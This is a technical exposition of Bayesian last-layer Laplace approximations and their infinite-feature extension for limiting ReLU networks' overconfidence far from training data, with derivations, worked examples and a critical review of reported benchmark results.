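The method treats only the weights of the last layer as uncertain. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn an input x into a vector of features φ(x). With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so a single weight vector w is enough. The logit is then $w^\top \varphi(x)$, and the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns it into the probability of class 1.

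By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of w after training is proportional to its plausibility beforehand times the probability it gives to the training labels. Kristiadi and colleagues start from a Gaussian centred on zero, with variance τ² in every direction. Apart from a constant, minus the logarithm of the plausibility is then

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

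The sum is the usual training loss. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the other term is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore already finds the most plausible weights, written μ below.

The Laplace approximation, which dates back to the 18th century, describes the other plausible weights by the shape of L around μ. The slope of L is zero there, so L looks like a bowl:

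$$L(w) \approx L(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\mu)^\top\left(H + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2} I\right)(w-\mu).$$

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the training loss, which measure its curvature. For two classes it is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\varphi(x_i)\,\varphi(x_i)^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the network's probability of class 1 for training example i. The exponential of minus a bowl is a Gaussian, in this case with mean μ and covariance

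$$\Sigma = \left(H + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2} I\right)^{-1}.$$

In a direction where the loss curves steeply, a small change to the weights makes the fit much worse, so the variance is small. If no training example has features along some direction, the loss is flat there and the variance remains τ².

In the two-input example, the features are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the gap between the logits is the first minus the second, so μ = (1, −1). Suppose there are 46 training examples at (1, 0) and 46 at (0, 1). The network's confidence is 0.731 on all of them, so each adds 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 to the curvature along its own direction. The total is about 9 in each direction. With τ² = 1, the covariance is s²I with s² = 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. With only five examples at each point and a very large τ², s² would be about 1.

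### The probit formula

The logit is a weighted sum of the uncertain weights, so it also follows a Gaussian distribution, with mean $m = \mu^\top\varphi(x)$ and variance $v = \varphi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\varphi(x)$. The network's new prediction is the average of σ over this Gaussian. That average has no exact formula, but the probit approximation comes close:

$$p(\text{class 1} \mid x) \approx \sigma(z), \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v}}.$$

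To derive it, one replaces σ(t) with Φ(λt), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. *MALIBO* (2023), a paper on optimisation, explains the choice λ² = π/8, which gives the two curves the same slope at zero. There, σ has slope 1/4 and Φ(λt) has slope λ/√(2π), so the slopes match when λ = √(2π)/4 = √(π/8).

The average of Φ(λt) over the Gaussian logit t is the probability that an independent standard normal variable Z is below λt, or equivalently that Z − λt is negative. This difference is Gaussian with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, so the probability is exactly Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)). Changing Φ(λ · ) back to σ gives the formula.

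The division doesn't change the sign of m, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. In effect, each input gets its own temperature, √(1 + πv/8), which has no maximum, unlike the temperature in density-aware calibration. At (2, 1) with s² = 0.1, the logit has mean 1 and variance 0.1 × (2² + 1²) = 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.731 to 0.714.

### Why the confidence levels off

Once a ray αx has entered its last linear region, the features are αUx + c for a fixed matrix U and vector c. The mean of the logit then grows in proportion to α, apart from a constant. Its variance grows like α², so its standard deviation also grows like α. Dividing the top and bottom of z by α and letting α go to infinity gives

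$$z(\alpha x) \;\to\; \frac{\mu^\top Ux}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,(Ux)^\top \Sigma\,(Ux)}},$$

provided Ux isn't zero. If it is zero, the features and the confidence stop changing altogether. A fixed temperature can't have this effect.

These are the confidences along the ray through (2, 1):

| α | Plain network | Laplace, s² = 0.1 | Laplace, s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.714 | 0.641 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.900 | 0.671 |
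| 100 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.671 |
| limit | 1 | 0.905 | 0.671 |

Confidence can still rise with distance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that if the layers before the last have no biases, confidence far along a ray approaches its limit from below. Scaling up an input within its last region then never lowers its confidence. In a network with biases, confidence can fall along a ray, because the biases matter less as α grows, which changes the direction of the features.

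### The two-class bound

Theorem 2.4 of the paper puts one upper limit on all rays at once:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \sigma(|z(\alpha x)|) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right).$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. The proof starts from the limit of z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the numerator of that limit has absolute value at most ‖μ‖‖Ux‖. The variance in every direction is at least $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$, so $(Ux)^\top\Sigma(Ux)$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)\lVert Ux\rVert^2$. The factor ‖Ux‖ then cancels.

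In the example, ‖μ‖ is √2. With s² = 1, the bound is 0.905 and the confidence along the ray through (2, 1) tends to 0.671. With s² = 0.1, the bound is 0.9992 and the confidence along that ray tends to 0.905. A guarantee that confidence far from the data won't exceed 0.9992 is of almost no use to a clinic that accepts diagnoses at a confidence of 0.9.

Part of the gap comes from assuming the worst possible features, which would be parallel to μ = (1, −1). ReLU features are never negative, so no input produces features in that direction. The highest limit on any ray is along (1, 0), where it is 0.831 for s² = 1 and 0.994 for s² = 0.1.

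A larger problem is that the bound has little to do with distance. Both steps of the proof still hold if we replace Ux with the features φ(x) of any input, since the extra 1 under the root only makes z smaller. The bound therefore also caps confidence on the training images. If Σ is large enough to guarantee confidence below 0.7 far from the data, confidence on familiar images can't exceed 0.7 either.

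The shape of Σ separates familiar inputs from distant ones. Suppose that the training data mostly have features along the first direction, so the variance is 0.1 along that direction and 10 along the second. The plain network gives a confidence of 0.993 to both a familiar input with features (5, 0) and an unfamiliar one with features (0, 5). The Laplace approximation lowers the confidence only to 0.972 for the familiar input but to 0.623 for the unfamiliar one, and scaling the unfamiliar input without limit raises its confidence only to 0.624. The bound is still 0.9992 because it uses the smaller variance.

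Kristiadi and colleagues also tried, on toy data, a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Confidence far from the data still levelled off below one, but the predictions near the data lost their structure. This would be expected if the theorem requires only some uncertainty, while useful predictions require the curvature of the loss.

### Uncertainty in every layer

Theorem 2.3 covers a Gaussian over all the network's weights, θ. The logit is not linear in these, so Kristiadi and colleagues approximate it by a linear function of θ near the trained values. In the last region of a ray, the logit is $u^\top x$ plus a constant, and the bound becomes

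$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \sigma(|z(\alpha x)|) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{s_{\min}(J)\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right).$$

J is the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the weights, and $s_{\min}(J)$ is its smallest singular value, which measures how much the weights can change u in the direction where they affect it least. The network must have at least as many weights as inputs. This bound can differ from ray to ray because u and J depend on the region where the ray ends, whereas the last-layer bound is the same for all rays.

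The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that limiting the uncertainty to the last layer ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. Averaging over the last layer's weights therefore doesn't help when a network gives a dog and a cat the same features.

Leaving the earlier layers out of the uncertainty estimate may matter less than it seems. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared linearised models that had uncertainty in only the last layer with ones that had it in all layers. They found no practical difference in the quality of the uncertainty on regression, image and language tasks. When they used the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones was 0.823 with the last layer and 0.842 with all layers,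 which is within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 GB of memory instead of 71. However, their large image tests used ordinary unfamiliar images, so they provide little evidence about scaled inputs.

### Two classes, with noise scaled by 100

Kristiadi and colleagues built two-class tasks from four image datasets by choosing the two classes a network most often confused. They also scaled 2,000 images of uniform noise by 100. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the mean confidence on real test images, followed by that on scaled noise.

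| Source of the two classes | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 79.4 / 67.5 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 / 98.9 | 90.5 / 97.6 | 76.4 / 50.6 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | 99.4 / 98.8 | 98.2 / 95.9 | 80.7 / 51.2 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 / 100.0 | 74.5 / 100.0 | 66.7 / 53.5 | 0.936 |

On three of the four tasks, the Laplace approximation brought confidence on the noise close to the minimum of 50%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for telling real images from noise was the same for the plain network and temperature scaling (0.113), as expected with two classes. On MNIST, temperature scaling appeared to raise the AUROC from 0.002 to 0.451, but this was probably due to rounding. The fitted temperature raised confidence on the digits, so many of those confidence values probably reached exactly 1 and tied with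 those for the noise.

The Laplace network was also less confident on real images. On CIFAR-10, confidence fell from 96.3% to 76.4%, although the predicted classes stayed the same. Temperature scaling gave a confidence of 90.5%, which should be close to the accuracy, so the Laplace network was probably underconfident by about 14 points. A clinic that refers every case with confidence below 0.9 would have to refer many that the network gets right.

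Kristiadi and colleagues also scaled up the real test images. The plain and temperature-scaled networks became overconfident, while the Laplace networks' confidence leveled off near one half.

### More than two classes

The theorems cover only two-class problems. For the full datasets, Kristiadi and colleagues drew 100 sets of last-layer weights from the Gaussian and averaged the softmax probabilities. This time they scaled the noise by 2,000. The table gives the mean confidence on the noise, with the AUROC in brackets. The all-layer version approximates the covariance of each layer's weights as a product of two smaller matrices.

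| Training data | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% (0.001) | 100.0% (0.068) | 99.9% (0.096) | 55.6% (0.973) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% (0.109) | 98.4% (0.100) | 17.4% (1.000) | 61.8% (0.876) |
| SVHN | 98.7% (0.119) | 98.4% (0.110) | 27.5% (0.996) | 62.4% (0.940) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% (0.028) | 99.4% (0.026) | 5.9% (0.999) | 37.1% (0.842) |

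The CIFAR-10 result of 17.4% is better than it looks, because it is close to the lowest value this procedure could produce. At such a large scale, each sampled setting gives almost all the probability to one class, so the average confidence is roughly the share of settings that favor the most common class. If 100 settings each favored one of ten classes at random, the most common class would still get about 15% of them. Confidence on real CIFAR-10 images fell only from 97.1% to 92.8%, a much smaller loss than in the two-class test.

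The last-layer method failed on MNIST, where the network was 99.9% confident on scaled noise and the AUROC was 0.096. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the architecture and training may have left the eigenvalues of the covariance too small. The MNIST network was a small convolutional one, while the networks for the other three datasets were 18-layer residual networks.

Other versions did work on MNIST. The all-layer approximation lowered the confidence to 55.6%, and replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which requires retraining, lowered it to 58.6%. Applying the last-layer method to a network trained with outlier exposure gave a confidence of 66.0% and an AUROC of 0.959. The failure therefore seems to come from how one network's features combined with the last-layer Gaussian, not from the digits themselves. An engineer couldn't have predicted it from the theorem, though,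 because even a limiting confidence of 99.9% is below one.

The method also complements training on noise. An ACET network trained on CIFAR-10 was still 100.0% confident on noise scaled by 2,000. Adding the last-layer approximation lowered its confidence to 16.0%.

Gains on ordinary unfamiliar images were small. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964, compared with 0.961 for temperature scaling. The method hardly helped against noise images altered, within the valid pixel range, to maximise the plain network's confidence. The Laplace version's confidence on them was still 99.7% for CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the theory, which limits confidence at large scales but allows very high confidence on a valid image.

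On familiar images, the last-layer approximation reduced the CIFAR-10 calibration error from 13.1% to 3.6%, the same as temperature scaling. On SVHN, temperature scaling did better, with an error of 2.1% against 5.2% for the last-layer approximation. The researchers may not have weighted the bins in the usual way, because with a mean confidence of 97.1% on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ECE of 13.1% would require an accuracy below 90%, which is low for this network.

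### Running time

Building the last-layer approximation for CIFAR-10 took 23 seconds, and it can be reused for every later prediction. Predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the plain network and 151 for the all-layer version in the table. For SVHN, the prediction times were 4.3, 2.7 and 393 seconds, respectively.

With only two classes, the matrices are small. A 152-layer residual network has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, so the method only has to invert one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the full covariance would have about 2 million rows and 4 trillion entries. Kristiadi and colleagues instead approximate the covariance with a product of two smaller matrices, one with a row per class and the other with a row per feature.

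The method takes little compute, which has made it practical for other tasks. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* uses it because an ordinary model becomes arbitrarily confident at time points far from a patient's recorded visits, and because the approximation is quick to fit to many small datasets.

### Tuning on noise

The level at which confidence settles depends on the prior variance τ², which Kristiadi and colleagues chose to give good probabilities on held-out real images and high uncertainty on images of uniform noise. The main tests also used uniform noise, scaled by 100 or 2,000. Scaling doesn't change an image's direction, so they tuned and tested the method on the same kind of directions. The 50.6% and 17.4% are therefore weaker evidence about other distant inputs.

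The theorem holds for any positive τ², so it doesn't depend on the tuning. τ² is also a single number, which can't hold much information about noise, and the results on scaled-up real images support this. Fitting the temperature without noise images was fair, since no fixed temperature prevents certainty far from the training data.

The paper proves that raising τ² lowers the confidence on every input, or at least never raises it. As τ² goes to zero, the plain network's confidence returns. As τ² goes to infinity, Σ tends to H⁻¹ if H is invertible, so the training data limit how much uncertainty the prior can add. The confidence then tends to a value of at most

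$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|\mu^\top\varphi(x)|}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\lVert\varphi(x)\rVert^2/\lambda_{\max}(H)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the largest curvature. The printed version multiplies by $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ instead of dividing by it, which contradicts the paper's own proof.

In the two-input example with 46 training examples at each point, even an infinite τ² raises s² only from 0.10 to 0.11 and lowers the limit along the ray through (2, 1) from 0.905 to 0.895. Tuning has much more effect in directions that the training data don't cover. If the features of scaled noise pointed mostly in well-covered directions on MNIST, that would explain why tuning didn't make the method work there, but the paper doesn't test this.

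One can also choose τ² without noise. Kristiadi and colleagues rejected the usual approach of maximising the likelihood of held-out data because it only evaluates the model near the training data. Daxberger and colleagues recommend maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. They call this more principled, and it requires no held-out data.

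With this choice, their default last-layer version lowered the mean confidence of a CIFAR-10 network on unfamiliar images from 76.1% to 69.0%. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.921 to 0.922, while an ensemble of networks reached 0.940. The images were at normal scale, so these results don't show how low the confidence would settle on scaled images. They do suggest that the method keeps little of its benefit on ordinary images when it is tuned without unfamiliar data.

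### Relying on the probit approximation

Theorems 2.3 and 2.4 bound the prediction from the probit formula, which approximates the exact average over the weights. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) extends the formula to many classes by replacing the softmax with sigmoids rescaled to sum to one. It performed well on familiar images. On ImageNet with a last-layer Laplace approximation, the formula gave an ECE of 1.0%, compared with 1.5% from averaging 1,000 random samples. The paper also proves a bound on the formula's error, but the proof assumes that the means and variances of the logits stay within a fixed range, which they eventually leave as the inputs are scaled up.

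For two classes, the exact limit is easy to find without the formula. As α grows, the sigmoid of the logit turns into a switch that is 1 when the logit is positive and 0 when it is negative. The average over the weights therefore tends to the probability that the logit is positive:

$$p(\text{class 1} \mid \alpha x) \;\to\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top Ux}{\sqrt{(Ux)^\top\Sigma\,(Ux)}}\right).$$

This is less than one whenever Σ has positive variance in every direction and Ux isn't zero, so the central claim still holds. Along the ray through (2, 1), the exact limit is 0.673 for s² = 1 and 0.921 for s² = 0.1. The formula gives 0.671 and 0.905, respectively.

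The numerical bound in Theorem 2.4 does not hold for the exact confidence, because Φ approaches one much faster than σ. With s² = 0.05, the bound is about 41 millionths below one, but the exact confidence along the ray through (1, 0) tends to a higher value, only 4 millionths below one. A valid bound is $\Phi(\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)})$. For s² = 0.1 it equals 0.999996, which is even less useful than the theorem's 0.9992.

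The experiments with more than two classes averaged samples instead of using the formula, so their success on three datasets and failure on MNIST don't depend on the formula. The researchers later acknowledged that the bound can be loose. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds another source of variance, which grows faster than α² and brings the confidence down to uniform.

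## The limits of the Bayesian bound and a way to reach uniform confidence

The last-layer Laplace approximation keeps a two-class network's confidence on scaled inputs below a ceiling, but in the two-input example with s² = 0.1 that ceiling is 0.9992, whereas uniform confidence would be 0.5. In the follow-up paper on the infinite-feature extension, Kristiadi and colleagues attributed the remaining overconfidence to the logit's variance growing too slowly, and added a source of variance that grows faster.

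### Quadratic and cubic variance

Suppose that far along a ray the mean of the logit grows like α and its variance grows like $\alpha^p$. The probit formula divides the mean by a number that grows like the square root of the variance, so the scaled logit behaves like

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha^{p/2}} = \alpha^{1-p/2}.$$

If p is 2, the scaled logit and the confidence both level off. If p is above 2, the scaled logit shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to one half.

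A Gaussian over the last layer's weights can't give p greater than 2, because the logit is a weighted sum of finitely many features that each grow at most linearly in α. A larger covariance lowers the limiting confidence but doesn't change p.

The extension adds a random function to each logit. To build it for a single input x, take n features of the form ReLU(x − c), where c is the kink, the point at which the unit switches on. Spread the kinks evenly between 0 and some limit C, and give each feature an independent random weight with mean zero and variance σ²C/n. At a point x below C, the variance of the weighted sum is

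$$\sigma^2\,\frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ReLU}(x-c_i)^2 \;\to\; \sigma^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc \;=\; \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3}$$

as n grows without limit. Kinks beyond x contribute nothing, so C can go to infinity without changing the result. The power is three because two things happen as x grows: each active feature contributes an amount that grows like x², and the number of active features grows like x.

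The paper attributes quadratic growth to the finite number of features, but infinitely many features give faster growth only if new kinks keep appearing at every distance. With σ² = 1 and infinitely many kinks all below 10, no new features switch on beyond 10, so the variance grows quadratically again. At x = 1,000 it is about 9.9 million, compared with 333 million when the kinks continue indefinitely. Kristiadi and colleagues mention a related case, the first-order arc-cosine kernel, which also describes infinitely many ReLU features and has only quadratic variance.

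The limiting random function is a Gaussian process, the kind of distribution over functions that SNGP also uses. Mirrored features cover negative inputs, and for an input with N values the construction averages over them:

$$k(x,x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i|^3.$$

Averaging adds variance as soon as any one value is large. A product would have given zero whenever a single value was zero.

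Along the ray through (2, 1) in the two-input example, the gap between the logits is α. With s² = σ² = 1 and one such process added to the gap, the variances and confidences are:

| α | Laplace variance, 5α² | Added variance, 1.5α³ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.630 |
| 10 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.588 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 1,500,000 | 0.532 |
| 1,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,500,000,000 | 0.510 |

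The confidence settles at 0.671 with the Laplace approximation alone. With the extension, the scaled logit is about 1.3/√α at large α, so the confidence slowly approaches one half.

### Uniform confidence for any number of classes

Theorem 4 of the paper covers K classes, whereas the earlier ceiling covered only two. For every nonzero input x and every class k,

$$p(k \mid \alpha x) \to \frac{1}{K} \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty.$$

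The theorem assumes a trained ReLU network with a Gaussian over its weights, and adds an independent copy of the process, with the same variance, to each logit. It also approximates the logits as linear in the weights near their trained values, and uses a version of the approximate probit formula that divides each logit's mean by its own $\sqrt{1 + \pi v_k/8}$ before the softmax. The means grow at most like α and the divisors like $\alpha^{3/2}$, so the scaled logits all tend to zero and their softmax tends to the uniform distribution.

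The limit doesn't depend on either approximation. For any single setting of the weights, the logits grow at most like $\alpha$, while the added random values grow like $\alpha^{3/2}$. Far enough from the training data, the random values alone determine which class has the largest logit. Each sample still predicts one class with near certainty, but that class is equally likely to be any of them.

By the same argument, confidence approaches the same limit without the Laplace approximation. Setting s² = 0 removes the approximation, and the example's confidence at α = 10 is then 0.601, compared with 0.99995 for the plain network. In effect, the extension divides each input's logits by a temperature that grows faster than the gap between them. Meinke and Hein's density model reaches the same limit by estimating where the data lie, whereas the added process needs only a centre and a scale.

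The process depends on the input itself, so the theorem also covers regions where the network's output is constant. When the example's last layer adds 3 to the first logit, the plain network's confidence is 0.953 throughout the dead quadrant. Adding the process lowers it to 0.531 at (−20, −10).

### Adding the process after training

Adding a random component to a Bayesian model normally requires refitting the whole model. Kristiadi and colleagues avoid this by shifting and shrinking the inputs so that the training data lie close to the origin, where the random process they add has almost no variance. The training data then provide almost no information about the process, so it can be added unchanged to a network that already has a Gaussian over its weights.

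The paper overstates how small the variance is near the origin. It gives the order δ³ for inputs whose squared length is at most δ, because its proof assumes that no coordinate exceeds δ. But a coordinate can be as large as √δ, so the correct order is $\delta^{3/2}$. With one input, σ² = 1 and δ = 0.01, the variance can reach 0.0003, which is about a thousand times the proof's bound but still small.

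A small σ² keeps predictions near the training data almost unchanged, but it also means that confidence becomes close to uniform only much farther away. If σ² is 0.0001 in the two-input example, the added variance doesn't equal the Laplace variance until α = 33,333, where the confidence is 0.624. Like the original theorem about certainty, the result about the uniform limit doesn't specify how far from the data an input must be for confidence to get close to that limit.

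Cubic growth from the origin also adds little uncertainty for an ordinary unfamiliar photograph, because its pixel values are no larger than those of the training images. The researchers therefore place the same kind of process on the features of each hidden layer, with a separate σ² for each layer, after standardising the features with the training data's mean and spread. A prediction then requires one extra pass through the trained network and some extra random numbers, which is little computation compared with the sampling that a Bayesian network already does.

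### Tests on scaled and unscaled inputs

When Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up real test images by a factor α, the confidence of the last-layer Laplace networks levelled off above the uniform level, and far above it on MNIST. With the extension, confidence fell to the uniform level at a fairly small α.

The extension was also tested on other Bayesian networks, using uniform noise scaled by 2,000. It lowered the mean confidence of an all-layer Laplace network trained on SVHN from 63.4% to 27.5%. This is consistent with the theorem's limit of 10% for ten classes, because the test averaged only ten samples. If each sample picked a class at random, the most common class would receive 27.5% of the picks on average.

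The effect is easier to see when networks predict numbers. For networks that predict wine quality, the average error bar rose from 24 to 1,949 on inputs scaled by 2,000, but only from 0.126 to 0.129 on familiar inputs.

The table gives the FPR95 for unscaled images. The researchers tuned the σ² values in two ways. One used only the likelihood of held-out familiar images, and the other also rewarded uniform predictions on blurred noise, much as CEDA does.

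| Training data | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | Extension, familiar images only | Extension, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.4% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 17.6% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

Most of the large drop on MNIST comes from the uniform noise images. The Laplace network accepted 99.7% of them, and the extension accepted none. On pictures of clothing, the acceptance rate fell from 19.1% to zero. On handwritten letters, the collection closest to digits, it fell only from 23.3% to 21.7%.

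The averages in the table do not match the paper's detailed results for five MNIST collections, which average 34.1% for temperature scaling, 29.8% for the Laplace layer and 4.3% for the extension tuned with noise. Dividing the same sums by six instead of five gives exactly the table's figures, so the published averages may include a sixth collection on which no method made a mistake. The methods rank in the same order under both sets of averages.

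On CIFAR-10, the largest improvement was again on pictures of clothing, from 34.7% to 16.4%. On CIFAR-100 images the FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 54.7%, but the AUROC got slightly worse, from 0.880 to 0.870.

### The price in calibration

Tuning with noise made the networks underconfident on familiar images. Calibration error rose from 2.8% with the Laplace layer to 12.5% with the extension on CIFAR-10, and from 4.7% to 15.8% on CIFAR-100. Tuning on familiar images alone raised the error much less, to 3.6% and 5.7%.

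As in the first Laplace paper, some of the reported errors are too large to be ordinary ECEs, but calibration did get worse. Tuning with noise lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on familiar images from 93.4% to 85.9%, while its accuracy stayed at 94.3%. The resulting gap of more than eight points between confidence and accuracy does not depend on how the bins are weighted.

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the model's lack of flexibility. Each layer has only one number to tune, and tuning it to add a lot of variance to outliers also adds some to familiar images nearby. Replacing the noise with small ImageNet pictures, which are closer to the training data, raised the CIFAR-10 calibration error to 20.3%. The pictures further improved detection for SVHN and CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the FPR95 rose to 39.5%, worse than without the extension, so the paper's claim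 that they improve detection doesn't hold there.

A clinic therefore has to choose between well-calibrated confidence on ordinary patients and better warnings about unusual ones. If its main worry is a laboratory value in the wrong unit, tuning σ² on familiar data is better, because the uniform limit holds for any positive σ².

### Ensembles and variational methods

The Laplace approximation is one of several ways to average over networks. Others include ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. Variational methods also average over networks, which they draw from a distribution over the weights learned during training.

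Ulmer and Cinà asked what such averages do when one feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed. Their Theorem 1 assumes a finite set of ReLU networks. In the region where each network ends up, its matrix V must have no zero entries. Four scores then settle at fixed values:

- the confidence of the averaged prediction
- the class variance, which is how much each class's probability varies between the networks, averaged over the classes
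- the predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the averaged probabilities are
- the mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these models can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs because they carry their level of certainty from seen data over to unseen data.

At first sight this contradicts the claim that Bayesian averaging fixes overconfidence. It doesn't, because the theorem says that the scores settle but not where. Suppose three networks have each become certain about a scaled input with two possible classes. These are the scores if they agree and if one dissents:

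| Votes | Confidence | Class variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.637 | 0.637 |

If all three networks give a familiar input a probability of 0.9, its entropy is 0.325 and its mutual information is zero. The scaled input looks less certain than the familiar one if the networks disagree about its class, and more certain if they all agree.

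The ceiling from the Laplace paper limits the level at which confidence settles, so both results can hold for the same network. In the two-input example with s² = 1, confidence settles, as Ulmer and Cinà predict, at 0.671, which is below the ceiling. Scaling a single input feature instead of the whole input does not change the ceiling, because the last layer's features are still straight lines in α.

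The two results differ when one averages only a few samples. The ceiling applies to the average over the whole Gaussian, while Theorem 1 covers a finite set of networks, such as ten drawn from that Gaussian. With s² = 0.1, the exact average along the ray through (2, 1) tends to 0.921. But ten sampled networks all choose the same class with probability 0.44, in which case their average confidence tends to 1. An ensemble's confidence also has no ceiling below 1, because its members can all choose the same class.

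Ensembles can remain confident on inputs unlike their training data. In tests by Kristiadi and colleagues, an ensemble trained on MNIST had a mean confidence of 99.9% on uniform noise with ordinary pixel values, and its FPR95 was 100%.

The theorem's condition that V has no zeros matters less than it seems. Along the theorem's path, each network's logits eventually become straight lines, and the softmax of straight lines always converges, whether or not V contains zeros. The proof instead relies on the gradient of the scores vanishing, which is harder to show and which the condition doesn't guarantee. For example, if a network's logits in its last region are x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − x₂, V has no zeros, but the gap between the logits is 3x₂ however large x₁ becomes. Moving x₂ from 0.1 to 0.2 still raises the confidence from 0.574 to 0.646, so the gradient hasn't vanished.

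The argument that a fixed score makes detection fail is even weaker. An RBF network's confidence also settles at a fixed level far from its data, and that level is uniform confidence, which is ideal. Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that the level seems to depend on how much the networks disagree, but do not determine how. Their theorem does imply that uncertainty eventually stops changing with distance, so a value a million times too large may get the same score as one a thousand times too large.

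Their experiments show that disagreement matters. On two interlocking crescents of points, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble both had open-ended areas of constant certainty. These areas were much less visible with an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. The researchers also tried a variational method that learns a Gaussian over all the weights, but they found no settings that made it work and left out its results.

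Theorem 1 does not apply to the infinite-feature extension because its random functions have kinks at every distance and therefore no final linear region. Its confidence also approaches a limit far from the training data, but that limit is always uniform confidence.

### Variational last layers

*Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) shows how to learn a Gaussian on the last layer together with the rest of the network, instead of adding it after training. The method needs no sampling, and the computation it adds grows with the square of the number of last-layer features, so it is very small for most networks.

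Training maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, the quantity that Daxberger and colleagues recommend for choosing the prior variance. *Flexible Bayesian Last Layer Models Using Implicit Priors and Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2024) gives the bound for networks that predict a number. Over the whole training set it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log \mathcal{N}(y_i \mid w^\top\varphi_i,\, \nu^2) - \frac{\varphi_i^\top S\,\varphi_i}{2\nu^2}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

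Here w and S are the mean and covariance of the last layer's weights, $\varphi_i$ is the feature vector of training example i, and ν² is the variance of the label noise. The first term rewards a good fit, the second penalises uncertainty on the training examples, and the last penalises a Gaussian q that differs from the prior p.

If the prior has variance τ² in every direction, then for fixed features the best covariance is

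$$S = \left(\frac{1}{\nu^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top + \frac{1}{\tau^2}I\right)^{-1}.$$

This has the same form as the Laplace covariance, but the features can adapt to the Gaussian during training. With ReLU features, the variance is still quadratic in α, so the confidence of a variational last layer has a ceiling but does not converge to uniform as α grows.

Harrison and colleagues report better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than their baselines. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) argues that a classifier of this kind can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in its learned features, and that it estimates uncertainty poorly where data are sparse. The objection is sound in principle, but Wilson and colleagues found no practical difference when they extended the uncertainty to every layer, so the limitation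 may matter little on ordinary data.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares a wide range of uncertainty methods under one protocol. One test used a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet and measured how well each method detected unfamiliar photographs of textures and of plants and animals. Deep ensembles and CreRL, a method that outputs a set of plausible probability distributions, clearly beat the single network. PostNet, a density-based relative of NatPN, was among the worst. A model designed to become uncertain far from its data can therefore do badly on unfamiliar photographs of normal scale.

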